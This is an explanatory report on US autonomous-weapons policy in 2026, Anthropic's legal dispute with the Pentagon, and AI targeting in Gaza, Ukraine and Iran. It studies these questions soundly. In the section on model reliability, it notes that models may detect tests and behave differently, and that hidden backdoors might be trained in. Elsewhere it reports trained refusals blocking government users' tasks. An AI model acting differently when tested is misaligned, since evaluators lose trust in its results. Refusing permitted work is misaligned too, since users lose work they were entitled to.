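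Software updates weaken the evidence from earlier tests. If engineers changed the targeting software every two weeks and restarted the count each time, they would need about 78,000 failure-free trials a year. The directive requires less testing than this. After a change, testers must confirm that critical safety features still work, using simulation where they can, and run further tests on any new mode of operation. Simulated trials are easy to run, but they are useful only if the simulator reproduces whatever would make the real drone fail. The senior reviewers must review the weapon again after a large enough change to its algorithms, targets or setting. The directive also requires developers to show that they can reprogram the software rapidly. This is sensible in a war against an enemy who adapts, but each update makes the old test results less informative.

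For this reason, engineers do more than count clean trials. They can give the drone a separate, simple mechanism that stops it from attacking outside its ten square kilometres or after its hour is up, and test that mechanism much more thoroughly than the targeting software. This limits the harm from a mistake without making mistakes rarer, although an enemy who feeds the drone a false position may also defeat the area limit. Engineers can also keep collecting data after the drone is fielded, which the directive requires when the chief operational tester asks for it.

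### The push for speed in 2026

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy for adopting AI faster. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) describes seven leading projects. One, Swarm Forge, is meant to find and test new ways of fighting with AI, and another would use AI agents in battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. The strategy doesn't mention the ethical principles that the directive applies to weapons. It also requires new contracts to let the department put a company's AI to "any lawful use", a condition at issue in the department's dispute with Anthropic. Defense One points out that the strategy doesn't cancel earlier commitments to human control, so commanders could disagree about which rules still matter.

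The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) followed on 5 June and gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, with annual reviews after that. It directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to test AI systems rigorously and hold commanders responsible for their use. It requires standard testing methods within 120 days and plans a national test range if money is available. It does not use the phrase "human judgment". The update is supposed to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, and either a stricter or a looser directive could fit that wording.

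In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz take the memorandum's safeguards seriously. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum requires speed and safeguards together. Horowitz, now out of government, sees more continuity with Joe Biden's policy than the White House admits and says an update was already expected. He is less sure that people will trust this administration to follow what it has written.

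The Pentagon's budget proposals give some reason to doubt that testing will keep up with new weapons. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon proposed cutting the budget of its operational test office by two-thirds. Under the directive, that office approves the operational test plans of major autonomous weapon programmes. For the same year, the Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had started in late 2025 with $225 million, according to CSIS. Better methods might let a smaller office do more, but it would have far more weapons to test.

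A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, sent Hegseth six questions about rewriting the directive. He asked how the rewrite would prevent attacks on American troops and on civilians in countries that host them, and whether the Pentagon had told allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. He also asked whether the autonomous warfare group had any staff working on civilian harm.

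By then, the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a draft defence bill that would turn much of the directive into law. It would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but make it more specific by requiring that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the weapon record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to log failures and near misses, which would help with the statistical problem by adding evidence from actual use. The bill would prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. But it also urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology.

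The House committee's bill was less specific and left more to the Pentagon. But it would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The change could extend the directive to the kind of targeting software already used in war, which it now covers only if the software counts as part of a weapon system. When Liang wrote that summer, the Senate provisions were still only a committee's recommendation, and their path through Congress was uncertain.

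In early September, *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, noted that the 90-day deadline was approaching. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive. It may have finished one internally, since the memorandum required an update but did not require its publication. Outsiders can still read only the 2023 text, so they cannot tell what any update changes.

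Meanwhile, the organisations that will buy and use the weapons have changed quickly. In July, the Department of War (the Pentagon's new secondary name) issued a memo, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, that put most drone and autonomy programmes under one manager. That manager reports to the deputy secretary, who can also waive senior review. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone efforts. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he wants to combine buying weapons with using them, so that front-line troops and engineers can improve them in short cycles.

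The command is due to start operating by 1 October 2027. It needs authorisation from Congress, but Vincent reports that, according to the planning memo of 30 November, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't act. The command's short cycles could conflict with the 2023 directive, under which small fixes would need new safety tests and larger ones would go back to three senior officials in Washington. To work as Hegseth describes, the command would have to either stay within limits the reviewers had approved in advance or press for looser rules.

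### How much delay is worth accepting

Supporters of faster adoption argue that delay also harms people. CSIS describes the rescue of two American airmen shot down over Iran in April 2026, which took 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel, and argues that robots should do more of the dangerous work. Russia already uses V2U drones, which can reportedly choose and attack targets without an operator, and it learns from every attack. "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture," CSIS writes. Hegseth concludes from Ukraine that the side that adapts fastest has the advantage. An enemy might also be harder to deter if it expected American drones to arrive years late. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026), a spokesperson said the Pentagon's counter-drone task force would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving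 threat".

These arguments are stronger against the Pentagon's buying system than against senior review. A system that shoots down drones attacking an occupied base is already exempt from the review if an operator supervises it. CSIS wants the armed forces to experiment with autonomy in exercises, and the directive doesn't count exercises or experiments as fielding. CSIS also blames much of the American delay on the services building separate, incompatible software. Senior review could still slow offensive weapons such as the tank-hunting drone. But the department doesn't disclose how long reviews take, so it is hard to know how much time a looser directive would save.

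Gallego also argues for review on military grounds. If an autonomous weapon killed civilians in a country that hosts American forces, that country's government might close its bases or airspace to them. An adversary would then have a reason to cause such an accident by fooling a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded in a hurry. Gallego doesn't show that anyone has tried this, but he asks whether the Pentagon has looked into the possibility.

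Horowitz is less worried about the rewrite. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys, and he wants Congress to make human judgement a legal requirement. Commanders have good reason to avoid weapons that hit their own troops. They have less reason to pay for another thousand trials in conditions they don't expect to meet, though those trials are the most likely to reveal an unfamiliar failure. The proposed cut to the test office is therefore more worrying than the order to rewrite the directive.

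### What a rival can learn from the directive

Horowitz says the directive was meant for the Pentagon's own bureaucracy. It was not a promise to China or Russia, which could not check whether the Pentagon follows it. The reviews are secret, the central phrase has no fixed meaning, and one official can waive the review. A rival that sees a drone capable of attacking by itself would be unwise to rely on an American policy to stop it from doing so. The White House likewise distrusts its rivals, accusing them in the memorandum of using autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight.

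The directive could still make a rival safer. If testing keeps an American drone from attacking a Chinese patrol by mistake, China benefits whether or not it knows about the tests. But tests that China can't see do little for crisis stability.

A rival might learn more from changes to the directive than from its wording. Leaving the 2023 text alone would prove little, since the United States gives up nothing by keeping a rule that officials can waive. Dropping the human-judgement requirement, or exempting offensive weapons from review, would be much stronger evidence of US plans. If the Pentagon keeps the new version secret, rivals may assume that it has loosened the rules even if it hasn't.

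Nguyen argues that putting the rules into law would make them a credible commitment. A law is harder to undo than a directive, because both houses of Congress would normally have to vote to change it. The Senate committee's records of failures could also let American legislators check whether the Pentagon was following the rules. But Horowitz reports growing concern that parts of the administration may not feel bound by what Congress decides. A law also wouldn't let a foreign government see those records or check the software in a drone.

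## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on use

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, supplied them to the Pentagon on the condition that the military not use them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the Pentagon insisted on removing both restrictions. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to shut the company out of federal and defence work. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully.

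### From a contract term to an ultimatum

The fullest public account of the dispute is the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. By January 2026 Claude Gov's terms were looser than the commercial product's, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example, but they still contained the two prohibitions. The Pentagon did not treat the prohibitions as a danger at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

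Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the prohibitions. It couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model that the department had installed. It had to rely on the department to comply, as states rely on each other under an arms agreement without inspectors.

In autumn 2025, the two sides began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The department wanted terms that let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language for three months. Hegseth's January AI strategy required the department's AI contracts to allow "any lawful use", which left Michael little room to grant an exception.

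Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's undisputed account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors, none of whom had raised such concerns or would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", which would exclude it from defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

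Amodei (2026) refused the Pentagon's demands the day before the deadline, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He pointed out that the Pentagon treated Anthropic as a security risk in one threat and Claude as essential to national security in the other.

President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology 73 minutes before the deadline, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told every company that did business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and the department told its offices to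 remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### Who should decide

The department's best argument is about accountability. Voters can replace a president, and Congress can change the law or cut the Pentagon's budget, but neither can replace the head of a private company. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington appeal. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier that can withhold a critical technology, or set conditions on it, creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

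According to Michael, for example, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a prohibition. An officer under attack might not have time to call, even if the company always agreed. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the two prohibitions, but requiring a call for an exception would still have given the company some say during a battle.

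Amodei accepted that the department, not a company, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He gave different reasons for his two prohibitions. He opposed mass surveillance even where it was legal and the technology worked. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He did not oppose fully autonomous weapons in principle, and thought they might prove critical to national defence, but he said current models were not reliable enough to run them. He had offered to work with the department on improving their reliability, but it had not accepted.

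The Pentagon also considered the prohibitions unnecessary because military policy or legislation already covered them, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. But Directive 3000.09 could permit a drone that hunts tanks in an empty desert without anyone approving each target, and Anthropic's terms would probably have prohibited using Claude in it.

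The department can also rewrite its directive. If it loosened the rules, an "any lawful use" contract would allow the newly permitted uses without further negotiation, whereas Anthropic's prohibitions would stay until Anthropic agreed to change them. The department objected to the prohibitions because it could not change them alone, which was much of the reason Anthropic wanted them.

### How reliable the models are

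Amodei did not give an error rate in his statement. In a January email to the department, he said the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Lin treated it as undisputed that large language models can give answers that diverge from their developers' aims or reflect mistakes in their training data, and that this risk grows when the models act with little or no human supervision.

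Even a small error rate matters for a weapon because the weapon has to make the same kind of judgement repeatedly. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would make three errors on average over 100 judgements and have only a 5% chance of making none.

But a weapon would not necessarily attack the wrong target as often as its model makes errors. Engineers could, for example, add a second sensor and let the weapon fire only if both sensors identified a tank.

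The department and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before the department approves it for operational use. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with model baselines and human responses. Good results would support using Claude for those tasks, but they would show little about its fitness to control a weapon unless the prompts also covered weapon control.

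Newer models more often detect when they are being tested. A model that can distinguish a test from real use may behave differently in the two, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. Running more tests that the model can detect would not fix this.

These weaknesses of general-purpose models show little about a purpose-built weapon. Such a weapon might use a small neural network trained only to find vehicles in thermal images, with radar as a check. The network might recognise tanks far better than Claude does and be useless for anything else. It would lack the general knowledge needed to work out that it was being tested. It could still fail in snow or mistake a painted ambulance for a tank, but tests of general-purpose models would not reveal how often.

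Amodei's claim about today's frontier models is therefore plausible but unproven, and it lends very little support to the broader claim that all autonomous weapons are too unreliable to use. Answering the question directly for Claude would require testing it inside a targeting system, in the conditions where the military meant to use it.

The department also used the difficulty of testing as an argument against Anthropic. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael described Claude as a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors, and warned that Anthropic could disable it during an operation. The government later retreated from the claim about backdoor access. Lin found that a deployed Claude model stays the same until someone replaces it, and that Anthropic can't access it. The government then argued that Anthropic could secretly train unwanted behaviour into a model before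 delivering it. Tests can't entirely rule that out, just as they can't prove that a model is safe to put in charge of a weapon. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other black-box model, which left only its distrust of Anthropic.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two procurement laws, so the company went to two courts on 9 March. The law before Lin, in San Francisco, covers the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. The law before the federal appeals court in Washington covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or otherwise manipulate information technology that the government buys. The second law's wording more easily covers an American company that is not an enemy.

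Lin suspended the contested measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. The ruling blocked the designation, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public. Michael's memo had cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the higher risk. His hopeful email of 4 March was also hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

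The Washington court left the other designation in force while it considered the case. The Pentagon reaffirmed that designation around early June, according to MLex's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*. The court upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

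The judges disagreed partly about what Anthropic's restrictions could do. Katsas stressed that the company trains some restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Lin examined one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency had been using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

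Lin and Katsas also differed over an episode in which an Anthropic executive, talking to a Pentagon software vendor, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Lin noted that Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company had no objection. Katsas thought the episode had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

Lin's account is more convincing about the two prohibitions, which were only contract terms and couldn't make Claude stop working. Katsas's worry applies better to trained refusals, since a user may not know in advance which requests will trigger one. But such refusals can occur in any company's model, including one sold for "any lawful use".

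On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's statements pointed to different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

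The court does not appear to have decided by early December whether to rehear the case. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but Lin's ruling stops the government from cutting Anthropic off more widely. Some contractors may go further than the law requires. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers suggest that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether.

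### What a supplier's refusal can achieve

OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, Canadian Lawyer reports. OpenAI announced its deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater". Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but only in a personal capacity.

Anthropic could impose its judgement about the risk on the Pentagon only through a contract, and the Pentagon could find another supplier. Anthropic's refusal could therefore keep Claude out of autonomous weapons without keeping out similar models. Those models might be no safer in a weapon, because large language models in general can give mistaken or unintended answers.

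A complete court victory for Anthropic would end the penalties, but it would not oblige the Pentagon to accept the two prohibitions. Anthropic's lawyer argued that if Claude didn't meet the government's needs, the government could choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Lin also left the department free to choose another vendor.

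A supplier has more leverage when its product is hard to replace. The government had considered compelling Anthropic to supply Claude, and in April White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, a new model with uses in cyber defence. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. But interest in Mythos, Anthropic's best model, did not lead the Pentagon to accept the company's terms for its other models.

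Several suppliers could achieve more by insisting on the same limits, but each would be tempted to take the contracts that the others refused. The government's measures also made refusing more expensive. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the value of its $200 million agreement with the Pentagon.

A law would bind the Pentagon whichever company's model it bought, so the Pentagon could not escape the limits by switching suppliers. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would write some of the rules on autonomous weapons into law. If Congress passed it, those rules would apply to every "any lawful use" contract, including contracts with companies that had never asked for them.

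## AI targeting in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

Volpi Hiebert recounts in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that American forces reportedly used Claude in their first attacks on Iran, hours after the Pentagon had blacklisted its developer, Anthropic. Neither of Anthropic's two prohibitions barred this use, because Claude was part of an AI decision-support system and officers formally decided what to strike.

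The laws of war apply to an attack regardless of what software helped plan it, but no treaty has rules specific to such software, and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons leave it out. The General Assembly held three days of informal talks on military AI in June 2026, after the heaviest bombing of Iran. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that speakers discussed the American targeting software, that the United States did not attend, and that Russia opposed any binding measure. By then Israel had used targeting software in Gaza, and Russia and Ukraine had put software into drones to steer them through the last part of an attack.

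### Gaza: a score for each person

Most of what outsiders know about Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, comes from six intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham. His investigation *'Lavender'* (2024), in the Israeli magazine +972, describes how the army used the system in the first weeks of the war that followed the Hamas attack of October 2023.

The officers said the army trained Lavender on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software then looked for similar patterns in surveillance records covering most of Gaza's 2.3 million people, such as membership of a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequent changes of phone. It gave each person a score from 1 to 100. Officers set the cutoff score for suspected militants and could lengthen the list by lowering it. At its peak the list had about 37,000 names. A separate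 program, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted the army when listed men entered their homes, where the army often bombed them.

About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was correct about 90% of the time. After that, the officers said, the army let them adopt Lavender's list without examining the evidence behind each name. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man.

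At that pace, one officer could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At two hours per name, the job would have taken 37 people a year. The army could have assigned more people or attacked fewer targets, but either would have meant giving up some of the speed that made Lavender attractive.

If the 10% error rate held across the list, about 3,700 people on it were wrongly marked. Some were police officers or civil defence workers whose communications resembled a militant's, and others shared a militant's name or used a phone that had once belonged to one. The estimate is rough because the error rate would change whenever officers moved the cutoff. The army also didn't attack everyone on the list, so the estimate isn't a count of deaths.

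The army's rules on bystander deaths may have put civilians in more danger than misidentification did. Two of the officers said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in each strike on a junior militant. In 100 such strikes, a 10% error rate would mean ten misidentified men, while the rules would have permitted 1,500 or more bystander deaths, though many strikes would have killed fewer people than the limit. Commanders set these limits themselves, and the limits would have applied even if Lavender had made no errors.

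The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. Its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. However, in a lecture before the war, an officer from Israel's signals-intelligence unit had described using machine learning to find new Hamas members by their resemblance to known ones, so the denial is hard to accept in full. It is less clear how often analysts followed the rule on independent examination, because six officers can describe only what they saw. To find out, outsiders would need the army's records of what each analyst opened and for how long.

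### Ukraine: attacks without a radio link

A small attack drone usually sends video to its operator by radio, and the operator steers it by radio too. The link is weakest near the end of the flight, when the drone drops low behind trees or buildings and comes close to any jammer on its target. An operator may fly the drone ten kilometres without trouble and then lose the video in the last few hundred metres.

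Terminal guidance lets a drone continue towards its target if the radio link fails. The operator finds a vehicle on the screen and marks it, and software then tracks the marked shape from one video frame to the next and steers towards it. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.

If each drone's chance of hitting rises from 15% to 75% and the attempts are independent, the number a unit needs for a 90% chance of destroying one vehicle falls from 15 to two. In practice the attempts aren't independent, because a jammer that stops the first drone will probably stop the next one. This makes guidance without a radio link even more valuable.

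Such a drone is no more an autonomous weapon system than a homing missile is, but the operator loses control of it when the link drops. After that, nobody can call off the attack if a civilian car pulls up beside the marked truck or the software starts tracking a similar vehicle. Neither army publishes figures on how often this happens.

Russia's V2U drone appears able to choose targets by itself. Ukrainian military intelligence, which examined captured examples in 2025, reported that they carried an Nvidia computer, navigated by comparing the camera's view with stored images, and could search for and select targets autonomously. This evidence comes largely from Russia's enemy, and examining the hardware doesn't reveal how Russia uses it. A crew might send the drone after one column that scouts had already found, or let it search a whole district for targets. Russia has shown little interest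 in ruling out the second use. Volpi Hiebert notes that a Russian diplomat told a UN debate in 2023 that "the priorities are somewhat different" for Russia on human control.

Bondar found in early 2025 that Ukraine had automated navigation and target recognition but still left the decision to attack to people. So there is plenty of evidence from the war about drones that fly the last part of their route autonomously, but much less about drones that choose whom to kill.

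Armies can also counter jamming without AI. Russia and Ukraine both fly drones that unspool a fibre-optic cable behind them, which carries video that jammers can't block and lets the operator stay in control until impact. The cable adds weight, can snag and limits range, so there is still demand for autonomy.

Keeping an operator in control doesn't guarantee restraint. Russian drone operators watched live video of the people they attacked in and around the city of Kherson. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that these operators had killed nearly 150 civilians there and that the attacks amounted to crimes against humanity.

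### Iran: from a list to a strike

In the Iran war, the United States used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It grew out of a Pentagon project begun in 2017 to sort drone video. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the system works, drawing on a talk by the Pentagon's chief AI officer.

Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield. It can suggest targets, give their coordinates and rank them by importance. Once an officer has chosen a target, the software proposes a unit to attack it, a munition and a direction of approach, and the officer can accept the plan by clicking on a screen. After the strike, the software can review damage reports and produce a new list of targets within minutes.

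People are supposed to check each suggested target before a strike. A former senior defence official quoted in The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) described a process in which lawyers review each nominated target and a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of US Central Command, said in March that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

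Accounts of Claude's role differ. Two people told The Washington Post that the combination of Maven and Claude had turned weeks of battle planning into real-time operations. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a smaller role for Claude, scanning and summarising documents, and says that military AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) said it was unclear exactly how Maven was being used. Cooper's account to the Senate in May, *Disruption, Change, and Opportunity in the Central Region* (2026), lists more than 13,500 strikes in 38 days but does not mention Maven.

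The pace of the strikes is well documented. Central Command had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, or about 460 a day. Maven with Claude reportedly suggested roughly 1,000 targets for the first day alone (The Decoder, *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*).

### The school in Minab

On that first day, 28 February, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian harm, has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. A preliminary American investigation indicated that US forces had hit the school, probably because of an error in their intelligence.

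The building had once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door. Walls had separated it from the base since about 2015, and by 2017 satellite images showed a play area. A letter from 25 senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) summarises press reports of what investigators found. An analyst noted in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but recorded this in a tool that was not connected to the database officers use to develop targets. Others reviewed the site several times in later years, but nobody corrected the database. According to The Decoder, that database dates from the 1980s, still relies heavily on manual entry, and should have been replaced years ago.

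In a more recent failure, senior commanders went ahead for the sake of "expediency" despite warnings in the databases that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date, according to anonymous sources cited by Cohen in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

These failures could all have happened without AI. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. The United States had been compiling targets in Iran for decades, and the former defence official who spoke to The Washington Post would have been surprised if the site had not already been on a list. Albergotti argues that AI would probably have prevented the strike, since software could have compared old and new satellite images or found the school through a simple internet search. It might have, but only if someone had connected the software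 to the target database and commanders had acted on its warnings, and they reportedly ignored the warnings they already had.

But the evidence doesn't rule out AI involvement. Klare says the preliminary assessment found that the school had entered an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, though this account conflicts with the others. Air Force Times reports that more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target. The Pentagon has given no conclusive public answer.

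AI could also have contributed indirectly if Maven allowed commanders to attack far more sites on the first day, leaving less time to recheck older targets. Three people familiar with the process told The Washington Post that older targets might not have received fresh vetting because of the operation's speed and scale. To test this, investigators would have to estimate how many sites the United States would have struck that day without Maven, and how many analysts would then have been free to check each one. The size of the campaign shows that the military had adopted the software on a large scale, but not whether analysts would have rechecked the Minab target without it.

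The Pentagon had not released an official inquiry into the strike by July. A general from outside Central Command submitted findings in April, and the command then kept them for further review. Cohen reports that the Pentagon had also not ordered the in-depth intelligence assessment that normally follows a notable strike. One US official said the investigation replaced that assessment. Other sources said the two could have run at the same time, and that Central Command had restricted access to interviews that might have helped officers who were still planning strikes. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) points out that the Pentagon took responsibility within a month for a 2021 drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul.

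Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026) reports that Cooper told Congress in May that the school stood on an "active IRGC [Revolutionary Guard] cruise missile base". Even if it did, the children were civilians and the classrooms were not used to launch missiles. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require.

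There is also no reliable count of other mistakes. Cooper testified that there was one active civilian-casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions, but also that his command had not investigated any other allegations, according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. An error rate therefore can't be calculated from those figures. The New York Times verified damage to 22 schools and 17 healthcare facilities, the Miami Herald reports, but that count can't be treated as a count of mistakes because some of the damage may have come from Israeli strikes or from blasts at legitimate targets nearby.

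### Why an approval step may add little

People often accept a computer's recommendation even when better evidence contradicts it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured it with 80 students in a simulated flight task. The students watched gauges and responded to events, and some had a computer aid that pointed out events and recommended responses. The students knew that the aid was usually right and that the gauges were always right.

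When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students working without one. When it recommended the wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though their gauges showed that the recommendation was wrong.

Suppose officers reviewing a list like Lavender's did as well as those students, rejecting 35% of the wrong names and none of the right ones. A list with 10% errors would still have 6.7% errors after review. Of 3,700 people wrongly marked, about 2,400 would remain on it.

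Intelligence officers may behave differently from students in a simulator, because officers know that lives are at stake. A larger experiment suggests that automation bias also varies with how much people know about AI. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Training could therefore reduce the bias, though a short introductory course might increase it.

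Unlike the students, who had accurate gauges, an officer with only a name and 20 seconds has no comparably reliable way to check a target. Neither does an officer who sees only a current photograph of a building labelled as a naval facility. Albergotti notes that without older images for comparison, reviewers would have had little reason to doubt that the Minab site was military. A second person who looks at the same faulty record is likely to repeat the mistake, even if they are careful.

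The time spent on each target matters because looking for independent evidence is slow. A command that spent an hour on each of 1,000 targets in the two days before an attack would need about 42 analysts working 12-hour shifts. At three minutes per target, it would need about two. In either case, the command could truthfully say that a human had reviewed every target.

The Pentagon had been losing the people who might do slower reviews. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, said that in 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs. Hegseth later cut the office that worked on protecting civilians, halting its updates to the lists of schools, hospitals and other sites that forces must not strike, a former employee told the Associated Press. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm reportedly shrank from ten people to one, according to Senator Kelly's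 office (*In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*).

An army could test how well its reviewers catch errors by slipping known mistakes into a target list during exercises, much as airports test luggage screeners by inserting images of fake weapons among the real bags. If reviewers caught most of the mistakes, their approval would be a real safeguard. A low rejection rate by itself wouldn't reveal much, because it could mean either that the list was good or that reviewers weren't checking it.

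Automation bias doesn't explain everything that went wrong in Iran. If Cohen's sources are right, commanders overrode a correct warning from a computer database. They also put too much trust in the database's label, "naval facility", and both errors made it easier to attack on time.

### Whether autonomy makes war easier to start

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that autonomous weapons take the place of soldiers, so a government that starts a war loses fewer of its own people and faces less opposition at home. It could then attack weaker countries with less political risk. The researchers also expect more small clashes between countries of equal strength, and any of these clashes might escalate. Better review would not reduce these dangers, because they don't depend on the weapons making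 mistakes.

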